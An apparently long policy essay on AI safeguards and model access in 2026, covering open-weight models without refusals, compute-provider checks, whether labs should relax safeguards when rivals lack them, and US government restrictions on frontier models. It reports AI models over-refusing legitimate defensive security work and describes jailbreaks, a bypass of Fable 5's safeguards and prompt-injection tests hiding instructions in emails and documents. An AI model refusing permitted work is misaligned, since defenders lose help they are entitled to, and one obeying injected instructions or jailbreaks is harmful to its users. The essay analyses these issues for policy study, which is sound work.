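The Hugging Face case supports verifying users more than it supports dropping safeguards. The filters responded to the text of the requests, which looked like an attack. If the providers had already verified Hugging Face as a defender, they could have relaxed the filters for its account. This kind of *trusted access* already existed, and Daybreak Blue now explicitly covers incident response. The problem wasn't unique to Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders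 were still facing high refusal rates.

But defenders have to be verified in advance, because OpenAI reviews every application before granting access and a company under attack can't wait for approval. Using GLM-5.2 also kept the attack data and stolen credentials on Hugging Face's own systems, which approval to use a hosted model wouldn't have done. Some defenders will want a downloadable model for that reason, even if every hosted provider trusts them.

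### Beyond the developer's reach

The same independence prevents Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, from policing everyone who uses the model. Z.ai can verify customers of its hosted service, but someone running a copy of the weights has no account for it to check, monitor or close. The model's built-in safeguards don't make up for this. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

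One alternative is for companies that rent out computing power to check their customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require this. The government would set a threshold of computing power high enough to spare most customers and update it as technology changed. Providers would keep records on customers above the threshold and report high-risk ones. The scheme would also need officials with the expertise to run it, and cooperation with other countries so that customers couldn't avoid it by going abroad.

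*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes stricter checks. Large customers would have to document their AI projects, providers would check their identities against international watchlists, and nobody could pass the threshold without verification. The aim is to control who can train frontier models and even to allow a general pause.

American export law still didn't directly regulate access to rented cloud computing in July 2026, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). The November rule on overseas data centres now restricts some of that access. The rule's limit of about 750 H100 chips, or 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in three months, is a convenient threshold for testing such restrictions.

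Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so a 100-million-token attempt at AISI's simulated network attack would need about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations. Someone would have to make about 15,000 such attempts in three months to reach the threshold.

| Use | Approximate share of the threshold |
|---|---|
| Training a new 3-trillion-parameter model | Well above it |
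| One 100-million-token network attack with GLM-5.3 | 1/15,000 |
| Undoing a 70-billion-parameter model's safety training for $200 | 1/20,000 |
| A 100,000-token conversation about biology with GLM-5.3 | 1/15,000,000 |
| Running a small model on a home computer | No provider to check |

The $200 row assumes that an H100 costs $2.50 an hour to rent. The real figures could easily be several times higher or lower, but that wouldn't change the result. Checks above a threshold can identify a company that is training a very large model, and possibly warn a government months before its release. But they would miss nearly everyone who misuses the model afterwards.

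Lowering the threshold would help only a little, because GLM-5.3 can run on about three data-centre chips and many ordinary businesses rent that many. To tell those businesses apart from criminals, cloud providers would have to look at what customers do with the machines, which customers generally expect them not to do. Companies that run open-weight models for customers and charge by the token would be easier to regulate. They receive the requests themselves, so they could verify users and apply filters much as OpenAI does. Attackers could still rent bare machines or use their own, but the most convenient way to run a large open model would no longer be anonymous.

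Computing thresholds are weakest in biology. A conversation about growing a pathogen uses very little computing compared with these thresholds, and even training a model can fall below them, as it would have for AlphaFold, the protein-structure model.

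## Are safeguards worth keeping when a rival's model lacks them?

Safeguards are usually still worth keeping, because many misusers don't switch to the rival's model and those who do will often get a weaker one. Safeguards do much less against determined groups once a rival's unprotected model is good enough for their purpose. The leading developers have nevertheless written rules that let them take rivals' weaker protections into account, which could gradually lower standards.

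### One request at three levels of access

Developers train the model itself to decline certain requests. Filters are separate programs that read requests and answers and can block either. Account monitoring looks for patterns over days or weeks, so it can catch someone who splits an attack into pieces that each look harmless. Limits on tools control what the model can do besides write, such as running code or connecting to other computers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, calls layering safeguards like these "defense in depth".

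Suppose a user tells the model that a security fix for their company's remote-access software came out this morning, and asks it to build an exploit for the old version and run it against the company's server to see whether the server is exposed. Either a careful administrator or a thief might ask for this. OpenAI's rules in late 2026 would probably apply to the request as follows.

| Safeguard | Free user | Paying user | Vetted defender in the top tier |
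|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Model explains the fix but won't write the exploit | Same | Model trained to refuse less writes the exploit |
| Filters | Standard | Standard | Relaxed for security work |
| Monitoring | OpenAI sees the requests but knows little about the user | OpenAI also has billing details | OpenAI knows the organisation and can remove it |
| Tools | Small model in chat, and a capped coding agent | Stronger models and longer agent runs | Agent can attack systems the customer may test |

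Anthropic would handle it a little differently, since Fable 5's filters would probably pass the question to a weaker model.

Paying users get better tools than free users but are not trusted more. Filters and refusals therefore matter most for ordinary subscribers, who can use a strong model without anyone checking who they are.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, lists three claims that can support a decision to release a model: that malicious users can't get harmful help from it, that monitors will catch them before they do too much damage, and that the people with access won't misuse it. OpenAI has to rely on refusals, filters and monitoring for free and paying users, but it can rely mostly on trust for vetted defenders. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), trusted users can similarly get exemptions from the biology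 and chemistry filters.

### The argument for dropping them

The case against keeping a safeguard that a rival lacks goes like this:

1. People can already get the same capability from another model with fewer protections.
2. Anyone who wants to misuse it will go there.
3. So the safeguard prevents little harm.
4. It also gets in the way of honest users.

If all of this is true, the developer should relax the safeguard. A Lawfare article comes close to this view, arguing that governments should focus less on mandating strong guardrails and more on securing computer systems.

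The argument depends on marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applies this concept to a different decision, whether to publish a model's weights, and examines what publication adds to the danger from closed models and older technology. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), which summarises the method, an analyst should specify the threat, assess the risk and the defences that exist without open models, present evidence of the added risk, consider how hard it is to defend against, and state the uncertainties and assumptions.

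The same steps work for a developer who is thinking of removing a filter. If the concern is a criminal who wants to break into people's browsers, the developer would need to know what the criminal can do with GLM-5.3 today, how quickly browsers get updated, how much more the criminal could do with the developer's own model unfiltered, and whether browser makers could cope with the difference. Pointing out that GLM-5.3 can write exploits answers only the first of these questions.

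Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that research was insufficient to measure the marginal risk of open models for cyberattacks or bioweapons. They also thought much of the disagreement arose because studies covered different steps and made different assumptions. There is now far more evidence on hacking, but still little on biology.

### Is the rival's model as good?

A rival's model that lacks safeguards is often less capable. CAISI, for instance, found GLM-5.2 well behind the strongest closed American models at hacking. A safeguard on the stronger model therefore prevents some harm even if every misuser switches to the weaker one, because some of their attacks will then fail.

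Let h be the chance that an attack succeeds with the protected model if its safeguards are off, r the chance with the rival's model, and s the share of blocked misusers who switch to the rival. The safeguards then prevent a share 1 − s × r/h of the attacks in which the blocked misusers would otherwise have succeeded. The argument for dropping safeguards depends on every blocked misuser switching (s = 1) and the rival's model being equally effective for attacks (r = h), which would make that share zero.

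On ExploitGym, the exploit-writing test, GLM-5.3 solved 130 tasks in six hours and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 293, so r/h is 0.44. On the UK AI Security Institute's three defended networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, so r/h is roughly 1.

| Comparison | If all misusers switch | If 90% switch | If half switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit writing, GLM-5.3 against GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% prevented | 60% | 78% |
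| Attacks on defended networks, K3.1 Pro against Mythos 5 | 0% | 10% | 50% |

Test tasks are only a rough stand-in for real attacks, and the calculation covers only people whom the safeguard stops. Safeguards on hosted models can fail too. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, or prompts that stop a model from refusing requests on many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a company can patch a hosted model when somebody finds a jailbreak.

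A safeguard also becomes less useful as rival models catch up. If open-weight models stay about five months behind, a safeguard on exploit writing may prevent a lot in August and very little by January. By then, though, the developer will probably have a stronger model, and safeguards on that one will matter more. The argument for relaxing safeguards is therefore much better for old models than for new ones. OpenAI already does something like this for verified individuals, who get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but not from the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

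The gap may be smaller in biology than in exploit writing. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad-style problems in physics, chemistry and biology, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 74.5%, GPT-5.5 at 79.0% and Opus 4.8 at 79.5%. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. But the test uses short-answer questions, not laboratory work, so nobody can estimate r/h for a biological attack with much confidence.

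### How unprotected is it?

GLM-5.2 does have safeguards, but they seem to depend on how people phrase their requests. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, such as sabotage and evading common defences, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks and kept the one that worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

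CAISI also gave the model ten exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench, none with an openly malicious purpose. Each task could run to 300 messages, and CAISI counted how many messages the model completed before it refused or a filter stopped it. GLM-5.2 never refused. Ten tasks is a small sample, but a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would have only about a 1-in-18 chance of completing ten without a refusal.

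So these trained refusals will usually stop an attacker who explains the crime, but not one who knows to ask only for the exploit. This probably explains why the nonprofit SaferAI, using different tasks, saw no refusals from GLM-5.2.

GLM-5.2 also answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. CAISI ran the American models with the filters that the public gets, but ran GLM-5.2 without any, as somebody using a downloaded copy would. The results therefore compare what users of each model face, and they don't show that Z.ai trained its model to be less cautious.

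CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on misuse because it tested only with prompts, and someone with the weights can remove the refusals altogether. Anthropic's September analysis of GLM-5.3 found that the newer model's safeguards were also weak.

Companies that host open-weight models can add their own protections. The Next Web describes Shieldstral, a small open-weight filter from the French company Mistral that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A hosting company could fairly easily put it in front of GLM-5.2, but an attacker running the model privately would leave it out.

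### Do misusers switch?

Some do, but little published evidence shows how many. Money is not much of an obstacle. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Skill isn't much of an obstacle either, at least for writing exploits, because GLM-5.2 needs no jailbreak for that. It also takes little skill to use the model through Z.ai or another company that hosts it, though running a large model privately is harder.

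Yet some attackers keep using hosted models when they could use open ones. In November, the British cyber agency warned that attackers were buying illegally resold access to hosted models, although capable open weights had been free to download for months. They may have wanted the stronger model, or found a familiar product with working tools easier to use.

Many misusers are also careless. A fraudster who types a criminal plan into the chatbot they use for everything else may give up after a refusal, or try again on the same account and get banned. A safeguard can work against people like this even if they could easily download a model better suited to crime.

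Monitoring also gives the developer evidence about attackers. Saxe cites two Anthropic reports on people who used AI agents to run much of an attack, one on "vibe hacking" and the other on what Anthropic called the first AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. Anthropic could investigate both because the attackers used Claude on servers it could monitor. If they had used a private copy of GLM-5.2, Anthropic would have seen nothing. What a developer learns can also help victims of attackers who use other models, since the methods are often the same.

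A developer who accepts the argument about rivals might therefore loosen its filters but keep monitoring. Filters interrupt honest users' work. Monitoring reduces privacy, but most honest users never notice it, and it remains useful as long as some attackers keep using the developer's model.

### When one unprotected model is enough

These replies are weaker when the attacker is a determined group. A state hacking unit or an organised ransomware gang can rent chips, set up an open model and keep trying. It will also test several models and use the one that works.

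Such a group may need only one success. Suppose it tries ten different targets, and its chance of success against each equals the share of ExploitGym tasks that its model solved in six hours. With GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 34%, it would have a 98% chance of breaking into at least one target. With GLM-5.3, which solved 15%, it would have an 80% chance. If Sol's safeguards led the group to use GLM-5.3 instead, they would more than halve the number of targets it breaks into on average, but would do much less to stop it from breaking into at least one.

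The result is different when success is unlikely with either model. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success with the protected model and 1% with the rival's, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 18% with the protected model and 10% with the rival's. Making the group use the weaker model cuts the risk nearly in half. The objection that "one model is enough" is therefore strong where the unprotected model already makes success likely, but fairly weak where success would still be rare.

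Biology probably belongs in the second category, because a model can't do most of the laboratory work and many attempts would fail for other reasons. A single success could also kill far more people than a typical cyberattack, so even a modest reduction in the chance of one is worth a lot of inconvenience. If an open-weight model ever made the work easy for a novice, safeguards on other models would add little protection against people willing to use it.

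Henry Papadatos of SaferAI draws a different conclusion from the same problem. According to The Next Web, he says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, defends open models by arguing that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. Their dispute is about whether to publish a model, so it doesn't help a developer decide what to do after somebody else has published one.

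### What honest users lose

The least controversial part of the argument is that safeguards burden honest users. Hugging Face's trouble investigating its own breach is a good example. If the rival's model is as good, a filter may slow defenders more than attackers.

But a developer can reduce this burden without removing the filter for everybody. It can relax the filter for vetted defenders. It can also narrow the filter for everyone, for example by letting ordinary users analyse published flaws while still blocking attacks on live systems.

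Honest users who switch to a less restricted model may lose some protection themselves. CAISI tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. Public attacks never worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to develop attacks against each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones.

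### What developers may do about a rival

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have published rules for this situation, and the rules differ a good deal.

OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability (OpenAI's two grades for dangerous models) without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it can change its requirements only in the area concerned. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it in April 2025.

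OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, and the protections on them, when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI makes the public acknowledgement a condition for lowering the required level of safeguards, but not for this ordinary review. If a rival's model is unprotected, the group could therefore accept safeguards it would otherwise find insufficient, without any announcement.

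Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind, is more permissive. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If similar models have few safeguards, it considers the marginal risk of releasing its own "likely low". The passage doesn't require Google to stay stricter than the rival or to announce when the comparison affects its decision. Google can also judge its security against theft adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. The newsletter writer frontierrisk complains more generally in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

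Anthropic used to have the firmest rule. Its first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a plan for itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. It argued that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses influence.

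Anthropic can now justify going ahead partly by citing the risk from other companies' models. If it does this when industry-wide risk is high, it must explain how its capabilities and protections compare with competitors', what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can normally approve the analysis themselves, but when this reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must both approve.

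| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a less protected rival | May lower required safeguards | May find the remaining misuse risk acceptable | May use it as part of the case for going ahead |
| Who or what must be satisfied | Rival's release confirmed, and no meaningful rise in overall risk | Google's own judgement of the remaining risk | Board and Trust, if the argument plays a major role |
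| Public explanation | Required | Not a condition of the clause | Required in a risk report, with possible redactions |
| Must stay stricter than the rival | Yes | No | No general rule |

Anthropic promises that, whatever its competitors do, it will maintain or improve its current protections against helping people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. None of the four capability thresholds in its policy concerns cyberattacks, so the policy gives less assurance about Fable 5's hacking filters.

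OpenAI's clause may soon change. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its safety framework because its models were approaching or reaching the most serious thresholds. Z.ai's models are the most likely to trigger such clauses, and The Next Web notes that the company published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

### How standards could fall

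Suppose three developers each block 90% of malicious requests, and one of them then releases a model that blocks only 50%. The second developer has a rule like OpenAI's and lowers its rate to 60%, which is still stricter than the first developer's. The third has a rule like Google's, sees two similar models with weaker protections, and lowers its rate to 50%. If the first developer's next model blocks 20%, the other two can lower their rates again.

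Each of the three developers could be right that its own change adds little risk. If one unprotected model already gives attackers most of what they want, removing or restoring safeguards on a second hardly matters. So even if all three prefer the original standard, none could restore it alone.

Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If a developer judges each change against the world at the time, ten changes that each raise the risk by 3% will raise it by 34% in total, although none of them looked meaningful. Measuring every change from the same baseline would avoid this. OpenAI already grades biological capability this way. It compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so a model doesn't lose its High grade because rivals have caught up. But OpenAI doesn't use a fixed baseline when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

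The requirement to stay stricter than the rival is a weak limit, because a model that refuses one in a hundred exploit-writing tasks meets it if the rival's model refuses none. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is more demanding, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition. The public announcement helps by giving outsiders a chance to challenge the decision. Approval by a board or trust may also help if its members are willing to reject a profitable release.

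Legal duties could set a minimum standard that doesn't depend on what competitors do. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's law and the EU's code of practice. The framework commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough protection. This commitment has no exception for cases where a rival is less careful, although OpenAI still judges what is acceptable.

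Rules about rivals can also raise standards. If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a model that can automate AI research, it promises to hold back as needed until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.

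On 1 September, four days after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that only a limited group of testers would get the model's full hacking ability. This was an easy case for keeping safeguards, since no open-weight model was known to match Astra. The case will be harder when one does, because OpenAI's customers will then be able to get the same work done elsewhere without refusals.

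## Who should decide who gets access?

Developers can reasonably choose their own customers if they follow published rules. A government can reasonably block a dangerous release if it has to give reasons, meet deadlines and allow appeals. The United States had no such process in June 2026, when officials and two companies settled access to three of the strongest models largely in private. Most laws on frontier models require disclosure but don't regulate access, and no law can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

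### The events of June 2026

President Trump planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony because he disliked the text. PBS reported that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The version he signed on 2 June cut the proposed government review period from 90 days to 30, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft.

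Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it early. Taking part is voluntary, and the order does not authorise a mandatory licence. It also directed agencies to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

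Ten days later the government used a much stronger power. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone, three days after launching them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

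The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

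On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol but, at the government's request, let only a small group of partners use it. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that about 20 customers had approval by then. OpenAI said publicly only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026).

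Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said the government had let it restore Mythos 5 to some American cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. For the next five days, those organisations could use Mythos 5 while nobody could use the more heavily filtered Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

| Model | First release | Interruption or limit | Available to the general public |
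|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 June, general sale | Offline from 12 June to 1 July | 9 June, then again from 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June, vetted partners | Offline from 12 June, partly restored on 26 June | Not released |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June, about 20 customers | Limited preview for 13 days | 9 July |

### Was there a good reason?

Officials wanted to find threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before the models became widely available, according to Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) also cites protecting critical infrastructure as a reason for the order. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, said Anthropic's chief executive had told Washington in April that he "had created a cyber weapon called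 Mythos". After hearing that from the developer, the government would find it hard to ignore a report that someone had bypassed the safeguards.

Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He found no risk that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't also pose. He said the government's action would hurt the United States in its race with China, and that almost nobody in his industry believed the action had a factual basis.

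Anthropic's own tests support him on the Amazon report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, but others with access to the report could check these results.

This one technique therefore added almost no risk. Fable 5 could still have added risk if attackers had found a bypass that worked on many kinds of request, because it could have given them Mythos 5's skill at writing exploits, which they couldn't get elsewhere in June. Testers had spent thousands of hours looking for such a bypass before the launch and hadn't found one.

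A short pause is easier to defend than the 19 days Fable 5 was offline. Officials couldn't be sure on the first day how far the bypass went, and they could restore a hosted model later but couldn't undo an attack. Running the same prompts on GPT-5.5 would probably have answered much of that question within days. Anthropic says the directive gave no details of the concern and that officials described the evidence only verbally, which made it harder for the company to respond.

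The legal basis was also doubtful. American export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, those rules are an awkward fit for Fable 5, partly because the answers that foreigners might have obtained didn't exist yet, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access to such answers doesn't count as an export. The department could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had withdrawn the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

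OpenAI cooperated with the government's approval of customers but objected to it. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argued that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from developers, defenders and foreign partners. Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but he didn't like "the government picking the customers." His distinction is useful because testing a model requires technical skill and perhaps secret knowledge of how enemies attack, whereas choosing 20 customers gives those customers an advantage over their competitors.

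### The unpublished framework

The White House went through the finished review framework with leading AI companies on 4 August and told them the framework wouldn't be published. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. People briefed on the meetings told reporters some of those details.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed records of who uses it, and even the developer's employees have limited access. Officials from several agencies take part, so no single office is responsible for the result.

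Reports that the framework leaves out open-weight models are probably right. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported the exemption the day after Axios did, and The Next Web and Fortune published similar accounts. The reporters relied largely on unnamed sources, perhaps some of the same ones, and outsiders can't check the text. But Axios also reported that the framework explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models after their release, which makes a misunderstanding less likely.

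The exemption means the review doesn't cover the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. A voluntary American programme couldn't have compelled Z.ai or Moonshot to take part, but it could have offered American open-weight developers testing before an irreversible release. It is unclear whether the exemption helps those developers. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that they may face fewer obstacles but may also lose customers who prefer a closed model that seems to have government approval.

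The order's definition of a covered model is also limited to cyber abilities, so it would miss a dangerous biological model.

The order's text puts the review, which can last up to 30 days, before the developer gives the model to its trusted partners, so a review can also delay defenders. Many press reports instead described the review as coming before public release. Suppose a rival will publish an equally good open-weight model on a fixed date, 143 days after the first developer would otherwise have given its partners the model. In the earlier illustration, a defender who waited 30 days for access and needed 90 days to deliver a fix had 23 useful days. A 30-day review would eliminate all 23. A launch partner who got access at once and could deliver fixes in 30 days would have 83 useful days instead of 113.

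The loss would be smaller if the developer still had testing to do during the review. But officials asked companies for models as close to release as possible, which makes it more likely that partners would wait longer. Government agencies could use the 30 days to secure their own systems, though that would protect fewer people than fixes from a big software maker.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the administration still hadn't published the framework. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework seems to have remained unpublished through early December, so although rules for a voluntary review apparently exist, the public can't tell how officials apply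 them.

### Who gains from the power to choose?

Early access is valuable even to an organisation with no interest in security, since a model that finds flaws in software can also write software. Whoever chooses the first users can therefore favour some companies, countries or political groups over others.

Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the most detailed case against letting the president decide who gets access. Conner argues that a review is voluntary "in name only" after the government has shown what it can do to a company it dislikes. Officials were already in a legal fight with Anthropic over its designation as a security risk when they imposed the export controls. Conner gives the hypothetical of an administration that, before an election, secretly admits the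 Republican National Committee as a trusted partner and turns away the Democratic National Committee.

No public evidence shows that anyone has used the framework this way, but the secrecy would make such favouritism hard to discover, and a company hoping for approval of its next model has reason not to complain. The concern extends beyond one party. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that a later administration will inherit any regulatory choke point and use it as a political tool.

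Large companies benefit even if officials are fair. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports fears that firms outside the briefing wouldn't volunteer for a review because they knew too little about it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of left- and right-wing groups that wants the framework published, and notes that the administration left most open-source developers out of the preview. A small laboratory can't prepare for a test whose threshold it doesn't know, while a large one can ask the officials it meets regularly.

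Foreign defenders have more to lose than American ones. The June directive cut off people in allied countries along with everybody else, and the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners on 30 June. A British hospital may run the same software as an American one, and the same criminals can exploit a flaw left unfixed at either. Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether any allied government would count as a trusted partner.

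The best argument for letting developers decide is that a customer rejected by one company can try another, whereas a government refusal can apply to every company at once. Developers also know their own models better than anyone else, and can remove a customer within hours of noticing abuse.

But private companies have favourites too. The first partners Anthropic chose for Mythos Preview included the cloud business of Amazon, one of Anthropic's main financial backers. There were good security reasons to include a company that runs so much of the internet, but Anthropic didn't need anyone outside the company to agree with them. Applicants whom OpenAI rejected for its cyber programme in August couldn't appeal. If only two or three companies have a leading model, a customer rejected by one may not find a comparable model elsewhere.

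Unlike a developer, a government can also impose the same limit on all the developers in its country. Without a common limit, one company's restraint may only send customers to a competitor. A government can act on secret intelligence about attackers, and voters can remove it. These are strong reasons for officials to set minimum standards and have an emergency power, but much weaker reasons for them to approve customers one at a time, since an agency is unlikely to know more than the developer about an ordinary applicant.

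### Reasons, deadlines and appeals

Several critics of the June decisions accept that a government may sometimes need to stop a release. Anthropic wants the government to have that power under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a vote in Congress to override the decision. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) that there was "No law. No process. No oversight." She has co-sponsored a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, to put a civilian agency in charge.

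A compulsory system would need a new law or existing statutory authority, and the order invokes none. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a system that lacked this authority. The James Madison Institute instead supports a voluntary proposal for developers to share significantly more capable models with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, a few weeks before release. This would be quick to arrange because OpenAI and Anthropic have offered models for such tests since 2024, but a developer in a hurry could ignore the results.

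Officials have a fair reason to keep some tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and the questions might reveal which attacks the government fears. Officials could still publish who decides, what kinds of evidence count and how many models they have delayed. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests using a computing threshold or a capability test only as an initial screen. Officials would then consider dangerous abilities, changes made after the main training, how widely people would use the model, and whether the developer planned to release the weights.

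Anthropic has proposed a more specific scale for bypasses like the one Amazon found, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | What would raise the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The bypass gives users much more than existing tools do |
| Breadth | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try, with little skill |
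| Discoverability | The technique is already public |

The Amazon technique would have scored very low on capability gain, since weaker models could do the same work. If officials had used such a scale in June, they would have had to explain why a low score justified a shutdown. The companies drafting the scale have a conflict of interest, because they sell or host the models it would apply to. An independent body such as CAISI could check the scores.

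Any appeal would also have to be fast. If open-weight models stay about five months behind, a six-month court case could end after a rival has published the same capability. A sensible law might let officials stop a release immediately, require written reasons within a few days, and end the restriction after 30 days unless the government persuaded a judge to extend it by showing that the danger remained. An applicant rejected by a developer needs something simpler, perhaps a second reviewer and an answer within a week, because defenders can't use a head start while they wait.

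### Which rules can reach a rival?

American state laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. It doesn't require them to vet customers or delay a release, but a developer that promises staged access in its framework can face a fine for breaking the promise. Ziosi (2026) argues in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

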